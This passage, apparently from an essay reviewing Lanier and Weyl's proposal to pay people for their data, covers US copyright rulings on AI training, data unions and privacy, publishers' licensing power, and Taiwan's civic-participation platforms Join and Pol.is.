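Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was for pirating books, not for training on them. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but taking them from pirate websites was not. If other courts agree that training is lawful, a company could buy one copy of a novel, train on it, and owe the author only the usual royalty on that copy.

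Alsup relied on fair use, the rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Two days later another California judge, Vince Chhabria, also found fair use in a case against Meta, but only because the authors had not produced good evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought such copying would often be illegal.

The most important later ruling went against an AI company. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle the question for chatbots. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, according to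 *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

Chhabria and the Third Circuit both considered competition with the people whose work went into the system. Lanier raised a similar concern on behalf of translators in 2014. Courts may eventually require payment where an AI product takes customers from the work it was trained on. This would not help most contributors, because they sell nothing that a chatbot could compete with.

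People outside the Anthropic settlement can still bring their own claims, and Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) mentions that some already have. Members of the settlement can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onward.

### Privacy, publishers and the need for new data

Payment might tempt people, especially poor people, to sell private information. Lanier and Weyl reply that people already give it away and have no power to negotiate the terms, so a union could protect them better than they can protect themselves. *Too Much Data*, by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, provides good economic support for bargaining as a group. It shows that one person's data often reveals facts about others. If everyone else in Maria's family has sold their genetic data, a company can already guess much of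 hers, so she has little privacy left to protect and may sell cheaply too. A union that negotiated for the whole family could take this into account. Tracing outputs to individuals would still require a detailed record of who wrote what, which could itself be dangerous.

Large rights-holders are likely to benefit most. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British government assessment that most reported licensing deals are between large rights-holders and large AI developers. If an author has transferred the rights to a publisher, the publisher usually negotiates the licence and may owe the author nothing extra. Lanier and Weyl propose a union that its members control. That might work for people who still own their writing, but a novelist who has signed the rights away would have to bargain with the publisher first.

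A falling need for new data would weaken the proposal most, because a union can threaten to withhold its members' future writing but can't remove what a model has already learned from them. Specialists can charge well for now because developers still want new examples from them, but models that train against automatic checkers need fewer examples in mathematics and programming.

Lanier expects people to keep inventing things that models will need to learn. He is probably right about some kinds of information, above all news. However capable a model becomes, it can't work out from old documents how a town council voted last night, so somebody has to go to the meeting or at least publish the result. Paying sources when an agent uses them may therefore last longer than paying for training data. It would help reporters and people who keep databases up to date much more than the billion people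 whose old posts trained models to write.

### Did half of Taiwan join?

Lanier and Weyl wrote in WIRED that almost half of Taiwan's people had joined a national platform for participating in government and sharing data. The figure is hard to confirm as a count of members. It probably refers to Join, a government website where people comment on draft laws and start petitions. Audrey Tang used to cite more than 10 million visitors to the site, a little over 40% of Taiwan's population of about 23.6 million. But visitors haven't necessarily joined anything, and a person who uses both a phone and a laptop may count twice. A petition needs 5,000 signatures to get an official answer, about 0.02% of the population, so the site can work well with far less than half the country taking part.

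Taiwan's experience shows that software, sometimes with machine learning, can help people govern themselves. In SayIt's *Interview with Nikkei* (2025), Tang describes how Taiwan began to use Pol.is ten years earlier. People vote on other participants' short statements, and the program groups those who vote alike and picks out statements that appeal to several groups. In 2015 this helped the government decide how to regulate Uber. Pol.is depends on people's opinions, so it is a good example of the collaborative technology that Lanier and Weyl want. However, it did not pay participants for their data, and it provides no evidence about whether other machines can replace people at work. Tang also worries about whether such methods can keep up, warning in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the speed and volume of AI are overwhelming democratic governments and that existing ways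 of coordinating people cannot stop criminals who use AI.
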